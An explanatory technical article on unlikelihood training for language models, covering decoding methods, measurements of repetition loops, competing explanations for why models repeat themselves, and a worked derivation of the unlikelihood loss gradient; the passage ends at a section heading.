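# Unlikelihood training: penalising bad text in language models, and why a list of penalties stays incomplete

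## How language models write text, and what degenerate text looks like

Unlikelihood training is a way to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and other text generators. It adds a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of unwanted text, such as a phrase the model has already used. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), from New York University and Facebook AI Research, introduced the method to address endless repetition and overuse of common words, two faults of text generators at the time. Researchers, including several from the original group, later applied it to copying, self-contradiction and other faults, with a separate penalty for each. One objection to this approach is that nobody can list in advance every way a text generator will go wrong. Judging either the method or the objection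 requires knowing how a language model produces text.

### Tokens, probabilities and likelihood training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Real vocabularies are far larger, and the one in the 2019 experiments had about 260,000 tokens.

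To write, a program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text the model starts from is the prefix, and what it adds is the continuation. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, x_T is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Likelihood training, also called maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), sets the network's internal weights so that human text gets a high probability. The training program moves through a large body of human writing. At each position it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, takes the negative logarithm, and adds up the results:

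L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In the textbook example, if the next word is "all", that position adds −log 0.44, or about 0.82, to the loss. If it is "that", the position adds about 2.53. The program then nudges the weights in whatever direction makes the sum smaller. Only the actual next token appears in the formula. The other tokens lose probability merely because the total must stay at 1, and the formula treats a harmless alternative and an absurd one alike. The context, moreover, is always human text. Even where the model would have chosen a different word, training carries on from the human one, a practice known as teacher forcing, so the model never meets its own writing until someone uses it. (Both features return in explanations of why models repeat themselves.)

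The usual score for a model is its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on human text that it has not trained on. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but not necessarily better writing. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, compares "she takes the bus to school" with "she takes the yacht to school". A reader of fiction may well prefer the yacht, but a model will assign that sentence a much lower probability, and therefore a higher perplexity.

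### Choosing a continuation

The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step, called decoding, uses these probabilities to choose one. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so after "So long and thanks for" it writes "all" every time.

Greedy search can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best successor 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best successor 0.9. Greedy search picks A and ends with a two-token string of probability 0.18, though the string through B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial texts. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token, scores the results and keeps only the best. With two partial texts, it would find the better string here.

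Both methods favour high-probability text. A program can instead draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so that "that" turns up 8% of the time. With a full vocabulary, this goes wrong for a different reason, because thousands of odd tokens each have a tiny probability but together are likely enough that the program regularly picks one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, sampled this way from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released that year. The output for a news story about stranded whales mentioned a "umidauda", apparently a species of bird.

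Several methods make sampling favour the more probable tokens. One is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy search. Another method, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. With k = 2, the toy example leaves "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, found that beam search tended to produce common phrases and repetitive text, so they used top-k sampling with k = 10 to write short stories.

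A fixed k suits some positions badly, because hundreds of words are plausible after some prefixes and only one or two after others. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, lets the number of tokens vary by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. In the toy example, setting p = 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", which have a total probability of 0.92, and drops "that". In a real model, the set ranges from a single token to about a thousand.

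A blunter method forbids repetition outright. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human-written news summaries almost never contain the same three-token string twice. So during beam search they set a token's probability to zero whenever it would complete a three-token string already in the output. This works, but Welleck and colleagues point out that it also removes repeats that people would naturally write. For example, a summary could not mention "the New York Times" a second time.

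### Measuring repetition

Degenerate output is generated text with faults that are rare in human text. To study it, Welleck and colleagues needed numbers, and for repetition within a continuation they used seq-rep-n, the share of n-token strings that duplicate others:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-token strings) / (number of n-token strings)

For n = 4, the continuation "the train was late and the train was late and the train left" has thirteen words and therefore ten strings of four consecutive words. The strings that begin at the sixth through ninth words repeat those that begin at the first four. That leaves six distinct strings, so seq-rep-4 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A text with no repeated four-word string scores 0.

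A separate measure, the next-token repetition rate (rep/ℓ), tests the model's predictions on human text, so the model's own output can't build up into a loop. It is the share of positions where the model's most probable next token already occurred among the previous ℓ tokens. The target is the human rate, which is well above zero because people often reuse words like "the" and the names of their subjects.

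Dullness is measured by comparing two counts over all positions in a body of human text: how many different tokens the model ever ranks as most likely, and how many different tokens actually come next.

### What the measurements found in 2019

Welleck and colleagues used only likelihood training to train a 16-layer Transformer, the standard network design for language models, on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. The model was good by the usual measure, with a perplexity of 25.64 on test articles, against 24.92 for a leading system of the time. They then gave it 50-token prefixes from articles outside the training set and had it continue each one for 100 tokens.

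Under greedy search, 43% of the four-token strings in its continuations were duplicates. In human text the figure was 0.5%. A continuation of 100 tokens contains 97 such strings, so the model repeated about 42 of them, where a human writer repeats one in every second passage. One prefix came from an account of a damaged aircraft and ended with the words "We're going in,". The model went on:

> he said. "We're going to crash. We're going to crash.

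and wrote the same sentence again and again until it reached the limit. That continuation scored 0.787. Another, which had to continue a list of the languages in a song, got stuck on the single word "Portuguese". A third was harder to catch. In an article about a basketball player, the model produced sentence after sentence saying that on some date in early 2012 he was named to some team, and since the dates changed, many of the four-token strings did too. It scored only 0.277, though a reader would see the pattern at once.

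The model also repeated too much when predicting a single word. Its top choice was among the previous 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the actual next word. This gap is smaller than the one for whole continuations, but it is informative because the model was given flawless human text to predict from. Some of the repeats were correct, but Welleck and colleagues found that about 35% of all predictions were repeats that didn't match the actual next word.

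Over the whole validation text, the model's top predictions included 11,600 different tokens, almost 40% fewer than the 18,900 in the text itself. The model predicted frequent words too often and rare ones too seldom. Earlier work had found that every generative dialogue system entered in ConvAI2, a 2018 competition, also used common words too often. Fan and colleagues saw the same problem in story writing, where many of the story ideas their model invented began with "the man". Readers tend to find such text dull because rare words carry much of the specific detail.

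The results depend a good deal on the decoding method. The table gives results for the same likelihood-trained model on the test articles, where the figure for greedy decoding is slightly higher than the 43% from the validation set.

| How the continuation was chosen | Duplicate four-token strings (seq-rep-4) | Distinct tokens across all continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 44.2% | 10,800 |
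| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 52.3% | 9,500 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 3 | 9.9% | 14,700 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 1.7% | 21,900 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.3 | 27.3% | 13,600 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 1.5% | 26,900 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 |

Beam search, which looks for probable text more thoroughly than greedy search, also repeats more. Sampling brings repetition down towards the human level only at loose settings, which allow less probable words. At those settings the model uses more distinct words than people do, which Welleck and colleagues take as a hint that the settings are too loose. Sampling also doesn't change the model's probabilities.

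Larger models of the period also repeated themselves. In Welleck and colleagues' tests, the medium-sized version of GPT-2 scored 0.506 on seq-rep-4 under greedy search. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy search, 73.66% of passages were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human passages. The perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 1.50 for its own greedy output and 12.38 for the human text, which means the model assigned much higher probability per token to its greedy output.

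These figures describe models from 2019. Ordinary chat models now loop much less, and in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) saw little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. Looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, the small open model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A response counted as a loop only if some string of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops.

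Ordinary sampling does not always prevent repetition loops either. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at default settings. Requests for prose led to loops in 0% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 7% with Llama-3.1-8B, while requests for structured output led to loops in 21% and 16%. Both teams worked with open models, many of them small, so their rates may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

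The loops have also changed. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that repeat the same logic in different words, which methods that look for duplicate strings don't detect. In an example from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept re-deriving one simple fact about two-letter words without making progress, and only later began repeating a single statement. Until then, a measure like seq-rep-4 might have stayed very low.

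## Why likelihood-trained models repeat themselves

Language models have kept repeating themselves through several generations, and researchers still disagree about why. Some blame the training objective, some the training data, and some a feedback effect in which repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Others think the model's predictions are mostly right and the problem is how people generate text from them. More than one of these explanations could be right, because a model may enter a loop for one reason and stay in it for another.

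### The training objective and the training data

Welleck and colleagues blamed the repetition on two flaws in likelihood training. First, the loss depends little on which token ranks first, although greedy search always picks the top-ranked token. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong token 0.5, while another gives the right token 0.3 and no other token more than 0.1. The first model has the lower loss (0.92 against 1.20), but under greedy search it picks the wrong token, while the second picks the right one. Second, the model never trains on its own output, so after a small mistake it has to continue from text unlike any it has trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely.

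Accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because models also predict too much repetition when all the preceding text is human-written. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and checked its top prediction at every position throughout training. Early on, about 90% of these predictions were tokens already present in the passage. The model learned to predict new words only gradually. When its loss on unseen text began to rise, which is where developers usually stop training, it still predicted far more repetition than the text contained. Further training brought repetition close to the human level, but by then the model had overfitted its small training set and its continuations no longer suited their prefixes.

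Guan and Huang attribute repetition to neural networks learning simple patterns, such as copying, first. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found something similar in a different task. The model must complete a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John handed a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Early in training, a small model, Pythia-160M, preferred the correct name in only 32% of such sentences, worse than chance, even while its general predictions were improving. Components that copy the repeated name had developed before the one that suppresses it. The model later recovered almost completely on this task, so an early bias towards copying need not last.

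The text matters as well as the objective. Guan and Huang trained the same model in the same way on three collections and measured how often its greedy continuations ended in a loop. With ordinary Wikipedia passages the figure was 60%. With passages made of randomly chosen sentences it was 96%, and with random sentences that shared almost no words with their neighbours it was under 2%. Likelihood training therefore doesn't produce loops on just any text. (The third collection is hardly a remedy, since nobody wants a model that writes unrelated sentences.)

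On a stronger version of this view, repetition in the training data is the main cause. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reviews the best evidence for it, a 2023 experiment that trained GPT-2 on portions of five datasets sorted by how repetitive they were. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Randomly hiding repeated words from the model's attention during training made the output less repetitive, which suggests that the link is causal.

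Vera Zúñiga's own comparison of 17 existing models complicates this. Each test starts from a random pair of tokens and keeps adding the most probable next token, given only the last two. With Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever, compared with only 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Something besides the data and the size must account for the gap. However, two tokens are very little context, and the pattern largely disappears with longer contexts. Vera Zúñiga also warns that comparing finished models cannot refute a training experiment.

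### Self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how a model behaves after a sentence has appeared. Wikipedia text almost never repeats a sentence immediately (0.02% of sentences), yet models trained on it do so constantly. They took a 16-layer model of the kind Welleck and colleagues had used, fed it a sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in each repetition. They could then compare, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

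When a sentence appeared for the second time, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability then rose with almost every repetition until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even with the random strings, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and reached higher probabilities, which is a problem for greedy search because it tends to produce such sentences.

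Part of the mechanism is known. A Transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promote whatever came next. Similar-looking loops can have different mechanisms, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two. In one, copying gets out of control, with induction heads overpowering the other heads. The other emerges very early in training, without a dedicated copying circuit, when attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

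Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DITTO, to reverse the effect. They picked a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to make each repetition less probable than the one before. If pₙ is the probability of a token in the nth repetition, the loss for that token is

L = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ · pₙ₋₁|)

Training treats pₙ₋₁ as a fixed number, so it can reduce the loss only by changing pₙ. With λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the probability halves each time, as in 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. With λ = 1, the probability only has to stop rising. Xu and colleagues took a model that had already finished likelihood training and trained it for 10,000 more steps, split equally between this loss and the likelihood loss.

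They compared the result with two forms of unlikelihood training. The token-level form penalises earlier tokens while the model reads human text, and the sequence-level form penalises repeats in the model's own continuations. The table gives results under greedy search. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a body of generated text resembles human text.

| Training | Duplicate four-token strings | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
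|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The combined unlikelihood losses removed far more repetition than DITTO, but Xu and colleagues report that the resulting text often had little to do with the prefix. Human judges who compared continuations of 100 prefixes preferred DITTO to the combined losses 65% of the time, and to likelihood training alone 84% of the time. Compared with the baseline, DITTO also lowered perplexity, while both unlikelihood models raised it slightly.

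Xu and colleagues then fed repeated sentences to all the trained models. In the unlikelihood models, the probabilities still rose with almost every repetition, even in the model that hardly ever repeated a sentence in its own writing. In the DITTO model they fell quickly, but DITTO trains on the same kind of text that the test uses, so this result is less impressive. The result for the unlikelihood models is more informative because it shows that a model can stop producing loops and still keep the tendency that sustains them. Xu and colleagues leave open why likelihood training creates that tendency.

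### Whether the model is right to keep repeating

The tendency to repeat may not be a fault. In an online exchange about what one participant called the "repetition trap", another pointed out that a person who saw a phrase three times in a row and had to guess what came next would guess the same phrase again. Human writers don't produce such text, but a reader who sees it should conclude that it isn't ordinary prose.

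For example, suppose that one text in 10,000 belongs to a strange genre in which each sentence has a 95% chance of being repeated immediately, and that in all other texts the chance is 0.1%. Before any repetition, the chance that the next sentence repeats the last is about 0.1%. After one repetition it is 8%, because the text is now more likely to be one of the strange ones, and after two it is 94%. The probability rises and then levels off, much like the curve that Xu and colleagues measured.

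On this view, the model's only real mistake is to make its text a little too repetitive in the first place. Most mistakes just leave a confusing text, but a repetitive text has an obvious continuation, which is to repeat again. Each repetition makes the text stranger and further repetition more likely to be the right prediction.

The other side was not convinced. It worried mainly that any search for the most probable text ends in repetition, so that searching harder gives worse results, and it is then hard to see what the probabilities mean. It added that models that generate images piece by piece did not seem to have the problem, although they also predict each piece from those before it. Its last objection was that people would expect the gibberish to stop at some point. This objection fails because a run of repetitions can be certain to end eventually and still be likely to continue at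 each step. In the example above, a program that chose sentences at random according to their probabilities would leave the loop after about 20 rounds on average. Greedy search would never leave, because it always chooses the option with 95% probability over the one with 5%.

Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding but still repeats itself far more than people do. This is evidence against the suggestion that a search over whole texts would avoid loops by counting their unlikely first step against them. The perplexities that Holtzman and colleagues measured on GPT-2 show why. At the average of 12.38 per token for human text, a 100-token passage has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, while greedy output of the same length, at 1.50, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A loop's improbable start lowers its probability only once, and each later repetition lowers it very little.

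In the doctoral thesis *Interpretation Errors*, Holtzman (2023) concludes that degeneration occurs when people treat probability as "correctness". If a coin favours heads, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nobody expects to see it. Similarly, the most probable text need not resemble a model's training data, and a user who asks for it has misunderstood what the model offers. Holtzman also attributes the problem partly to the models, citing repetition loops as a sign that they learn some patterns more easily than others and so misrepresent their training data.

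Guan and Huang found that models over-predict repetition in ordinary human passages, which would not happen if models were simply right about repetitive text. The "correct prediction" view explains this finding less well than it explains why loops last. A direct test would be to collect real texts in which a sentence occurs ten times in a row, measure the share that repeat it an eleventh time, and compare that share with the model's probability of an eleventh repetition.

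Pipis and colleagues trained small Transformers on an artificial puzzle in which a walker must find its way through a network of points. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the trained model behaved normally at first, but after it had gone round a loop a few times, the probability that it would go round again rose towards 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A handful of repetitive documents in a large training set could plausibly have the same effect on a language model.

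### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle to find out how reasoning models get into loops. Several branches lead out from a central point, and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but picking the right branch is hard. If there are five branches and the model cannot tell them apart, it maximises likelihood by giving each one a probability of 0.14. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most probable single choice, so greedy search takes it every time, even though the branches together have a probability of 0.7. Welleck and colleagues saw this weakness in the likelihood objective, which can leave the wrong choice ranked first even when the probabilities are as good as the model can make them.

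The trained models behaved much as this predicts. They reached the goal in 5% of cases under greedy search, compared with 20% for guessing. Higher temperatures broke most of the loops but didn't teach the model the route to the goal. When the training walks sometimes included wrong branches, the model's responses at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

Loops also appeared in a variant with no hard choice, where the training walks took branches at random. The model learned slight preferences among the branches, and these persisted from one visit to the next. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second choice on 60%. Self-reinforcement might explain the stable top choice, but it is less likely to explain the stable second choice, which greedy search had never taken. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried branches removed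 the loops under greedy search.

Real reasoning models fit this picture. Among Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of its answers to contest problems under greedy search, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones. In one case, Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's text from just before the final loop and gave it to its larger teacher model, which made progress from that point, also under greedy search.

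*Circular Reasoning* likewise separates the start of a loop from its persistence. It tested models on 700 arithmetic and logic problems chosen to provoke loops. Before a model began repeating statements, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent as it repeatedly tried to get past an obstacle. Once the repetition had begun, the model's attention shifted further towards the most recent text, which by then consisted of repeats, and its uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. These measurements don't prove what causes a loop, but they are consistent with the model getting stuck and the repetition then reinforcing itself.

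The two studies disagree about how model size affects looping. *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link between the two. Its looping rates for the distilled Qwen models fall from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but those for the newer Qwen3 models stay near 30% at every size. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, looped on 5% to 7% of the problems. Some of the tasks, such as long division to hundreds of digits, call for repetitive output, so a larger model may gain little on them.

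This work suggests that repetition has several causes. Errors in what the model has learned lead it into a loop, greedy or low-temperature decoding turns a modest preference into a fixed choice, and self-reinforcement makes the loop hard to leave.

### What a penalty could remove

If models repeat themselves because they rank repeated tokens too high, a penalty that lowers the rank of those tokens addresses the cause, at least at the positions where it applies. If the cause is mistakes that build up as the model generates text, the penalty has to apply to that generated text, which is why unlikelihood training has a sequence-level form. If the cause is self-reinforcement, the penalty has to change how the model responds to repeated text. Xu and colleagues' test suggests that neither form of unlikelihood training does this, and that the trained model avoids loops mainly by not starting them.

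If continuing a loop is instead the correct prediction, training with a penalty like DITTO's makes the model's predictions about repetitive documents less accurate in order to improve the text it generates. This loss of accuracy may be negligible, since ordinary articles contain hardly any repetitive passages, and DITTO improved the model's perplexity on those articles. For Holtzman, the natural remedy is a better decoding method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

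A penalty on repetition helps least when a model starts looping because it is stuck. Lowering the probability of repeated words does not help it choose which branch to take or work out how to finish a proof. The model may instead restate the same argument in different words, as some reasoning models already do before they start repeating themselves verbatim.

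## The unlikelihood loss and its gradient

Likelihood training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a cost for every token on a list of unwanted ones, which Welleck and colleagues call negative candidates. If the model gives a candidate the probability p, the cost is

−log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss is close to zero when p is small (0.01 at p = 0.01) and grows quickly as p approaches 1 (0.92 at p = 0.6 and 4.6 at p = 0.99). Since 1 − p is the probability that the model writes any other token, this is the likelihood loss for the event "some other token", and it is the same whether the replacement is good or bad.

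### Penalising earlier tokens in human text

The token-level loss adds this cost to ordinary training on human text. At each position, the total is

L = −log p(xₜ) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

where xₜ is the correct next token, the sum runs over the candidates c, and all the probabilities depend on the text so far. The number α sets the weight of the penalty, and at α = 0 only the likelihood loss remains. Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 against repetition.

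The candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next one. Suppose the text so far is "the train was late and the" and the next word is "train". The candidates are then "the", "was", "late" and "and", while "train" is left out because it is correct here. Each candidate counts once, however often it has appeared. A program can build this list from the text without human labelling. Welleck and colleagues expected penalising these candidates to discourage overused words as well as wrong repeats, because words like "the" are almost always on the list.

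The list is crude, though. The training sequences were 1,536 tokens long, so by the end of one the list can contain hundreds of tokens, many of which a writer could properly use again. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, considered the long list a source of noise and took candidates for their own method only from the previous 60 tokens.

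Exempting the correct token doesn't fully protect legitimate repetition either. Suppose that in a certain kind of context, people reuse a particular earlier word half the time. Likelihood training alone would teach the model to give that word a probability of 0.5. With the penalty, training still raises the word's probability when it comes next, but lowers it more strongly when it doesn't. If the word is the only candidate for the penalty, the average loss is lowest when the model divides the true odds by 1 + α. With α = 1, even odds become odds of 1 to 2, so the probability drops to one third. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore predict less repetition than human text contains, though the probabilities of the other tokens would stay in the correct proportions.

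### Penalising repeats in the model's own text

The sequence-level loss applies the same cost to the model's own continuations. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, write out the procedure as an algorithm. With the settings that Welleck and colleagues used, one update goes as follows:

1. Take a prefix of 50 tokens from the training text.
2. Let the model continue it for 100 tokens by greedy search.
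3. Find every string of n tokens that has already occurred earlier in the continuation, and mark all the tokens in the later copy.
4. For each marked token, compute −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gave it at that point. Unmarked tokens cost nothing.
5. Average the costs over the continuation, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the average.

The program does this for a batch of prefixes at once. Each update has a 50% chance of being of this kind. Otherwise, the program makes an ordinary update on human text, with the loss from the model's earlier training (likelihood alone or the token-level loss). Writing continuations is slow, but Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 updates, counting both kinds, after up to 150,000 updates of initial training.

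In the continuation "the train was late and the train was late and the train left", with n = 4, the program marks the sixth to twelfth words, from the second "the" to the third "train". It doesn't mark the first five words or "left", which ended the repetition. The second "the" was a good word after "and", and the program marks it only because the next three words completed a repeated four-word sequence.

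Each marked position has a single candidate, the token the model wrote. There is no correct token for that position, because no human wrote this text and nobody has supplied a better continuation.

### Deriving the gradient

A loss changes a model through its gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each of the model's numbers. The effect is easiest to see on the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Raising a token's own logit raises its probability, and raising any other logit lowers it. If aᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability, the rates of change for a token c are

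∂p_c/∂a_c = p_c(1 − p_c)

∂p_c/∂aᵢ = −p_c pᵢ, for any other token i

Training moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss. The push on a logit is the size and direction of this movement, leaving out the learning rate, which scales every push equally. The likelihood loss, −log p_k, has derivative −1/p_k with respect to p_k. Multiplying this by the rates above and reversing the sign gives a push of 1 − p_k on the correct token k and −pᵢ on every other token i, so the logit of each wrong token falls in proportion to that token's probability.

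For the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_c), the derivative with respect to p_c is 1/(1 − p_c). The same steps give these pushes:

- on the candidate: −p_c
- on any other token i: +p_c · pᵢ/(1 − p_c)

The fraction pᵢ/(1 − p_c) is token i's share of the probability not assigned to the candidate. So the candidate's logit goes down by p_c, and the other logits go up by a total of p_c, split according to these shares.

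Adding the two losses, with weight α on the penalty, gives the token-level pushes for a single candidate:

- on the correct token: 1 − p_k + α · p_c p_k/(1 − p_c)
- on the candidate: −(1 + α) · p_c
- on any other token i: −pᵢ + α · p_c pᵢ/(1 − p_c)

### An example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. One is correct, and one is a bad token on the list. Another is just as bad but not on the list, and the last is harmless. With α = 1, the pushes are:

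| Token | Probability | Likelihood alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.30 | +1.10 |
| Bad, listed | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| Bad, unlisted | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.025 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on the listed token and strengthens the upward push on the correct one. But it also reverses the push on the unlisted bad token, so its logit rises. With one candidate, this reversal happens whenever the candidate's probability is above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 here. Below that, the likelihood term outweighs the penalty and the logits of all the wrong tokens fall.

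After a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the logits, the unlisted token's probability rises from 0.150 to 0.158 with both losses. With likelihood alone it rises to 0.151, even though its logit falls, because the listed token loses enough probability that every other token gains a little. The correct token reaches 0.233 with both losses and 0.221 with likelihood alone. So the penalty speeds up learning of the correct token but also gives the unlisted bad token a small lift. If training continued at this position with the same correct token, the listed token's probability would soon fall below 0.5 and the lift would end.

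The formula shows that the push on the correct token can never be negative, and in the example it is +1.10. Lin and colleagues point out that this push is larger than 1 when the candidate's probability is above 1/(1 + α), and argue that training would then lower the correct token's probability to bring the gradient to zero. This objection to the token-level loss misreads the gradient, because training follows the gradient's direction and doesn't minimise its size.

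Their own method, ScaleGrad, avoids the reversal in another way. Before computing the likelihood loss, it multiplies the probability of every token that hasn't yet appeared by a number γ below 1, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the listed token is the only one of the four that has already appeared, and γ = 0.2, the pushes are about +0.94, −0.88, −0.04 and −0.01. The unlisted bad token still goes down, though less than under ordinary likelihood training.

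### Several candidates at once

In real text the token-level list is long, and the candidates affect one another. Each penalty pushes up every token except its own target, including the other candidates. The total push from the penalties on candidate i, before the weight α, is

−pᵢ · (1 − the sum of p_c/(1 − p_c) over the other candidates)

This is positive when the sum is above 1. In the example, the penalties still raise the second bad token's logit when that token is also on the list. Its own penalty contributes −0.15 and the penalty on the 0.60 token contributes +0.225, for a total of +0.075. Likelihood training adds −0.15, so the logit falls by 0.075. If the first bad token had a probability above two thirds, the second token's logit would rise even with likelihood training included.

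Jiang and colleagues identified both problems, that the penalty raises unlisted tokens and that it doesn't reliably lower listed ones. They proposed a contrastive loss that compares the candidates directly with the correct token:

L = log(1 + Σ e^(a_c − a_k))

With only the 0.60 token on the list, this loss pushes the correct token's logit up by 0.75 and the listed token's logit down by 0.75, and leaves the other two unchanged. It is added to the likelihood loss, which still pushes all wrong tokens down. But it needs a correct token to compare against, so it can't simply replace the sequence-level loss.

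### When no token is correct

The sequence-level loss applies only the penalty, so its pushes are those in the "penalty alone" column: +0.30, −0.60, +0.225 and +0.075. The token in the first row is still a good choice, but the loss doesn't take that into account. The good token gains more than the unlisted bad one only because it started with a higher probability. If their probabilities were swapped, the bad token would gain more. The gap between them also widens, since the more probable token gets the larger push.

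*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this redistribution deliberately. It applies the unlikelihood loss to wrong solutions that have high probability under the model, to move probability towards other solutions that may be correct. This is meant to make the model try more varied solutions during later reinforcement learning. The gradient guarantees that other tokens gain probability, but whether those tokens lead to a correct solution depends on which ones the model already made likely.

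With the sequence-level loss, the ordinary likelihood updates between sequence-level updates provide some protection. They lower the probability of all kinds of wrong tokens, but in human-written contexts, so they help with a replacement error only if their effect carries over to the model's own text. The calculation for four independent logits also leaves out the network's shared weights, through which an update at one position changes predictions at many others. Only measurements on trained networks can show where the probability goes.

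The gradient may also explain why penalising random tokens can reduce repetition. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the generated tokens instead of the repeated ones, the share of duplicate four-token strings under greedy search fell from 43% to 25%. Penalising actual repeats cut it to 13%. The push on a candidate equals its probability, and tokens in a loop have very high probabilities, so even a random penalty falls most heavily on loops. However, penalising 90% of the tokens did not help under greedy search, and they left the reason for future work.

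### Why the loss does not simply lower log p

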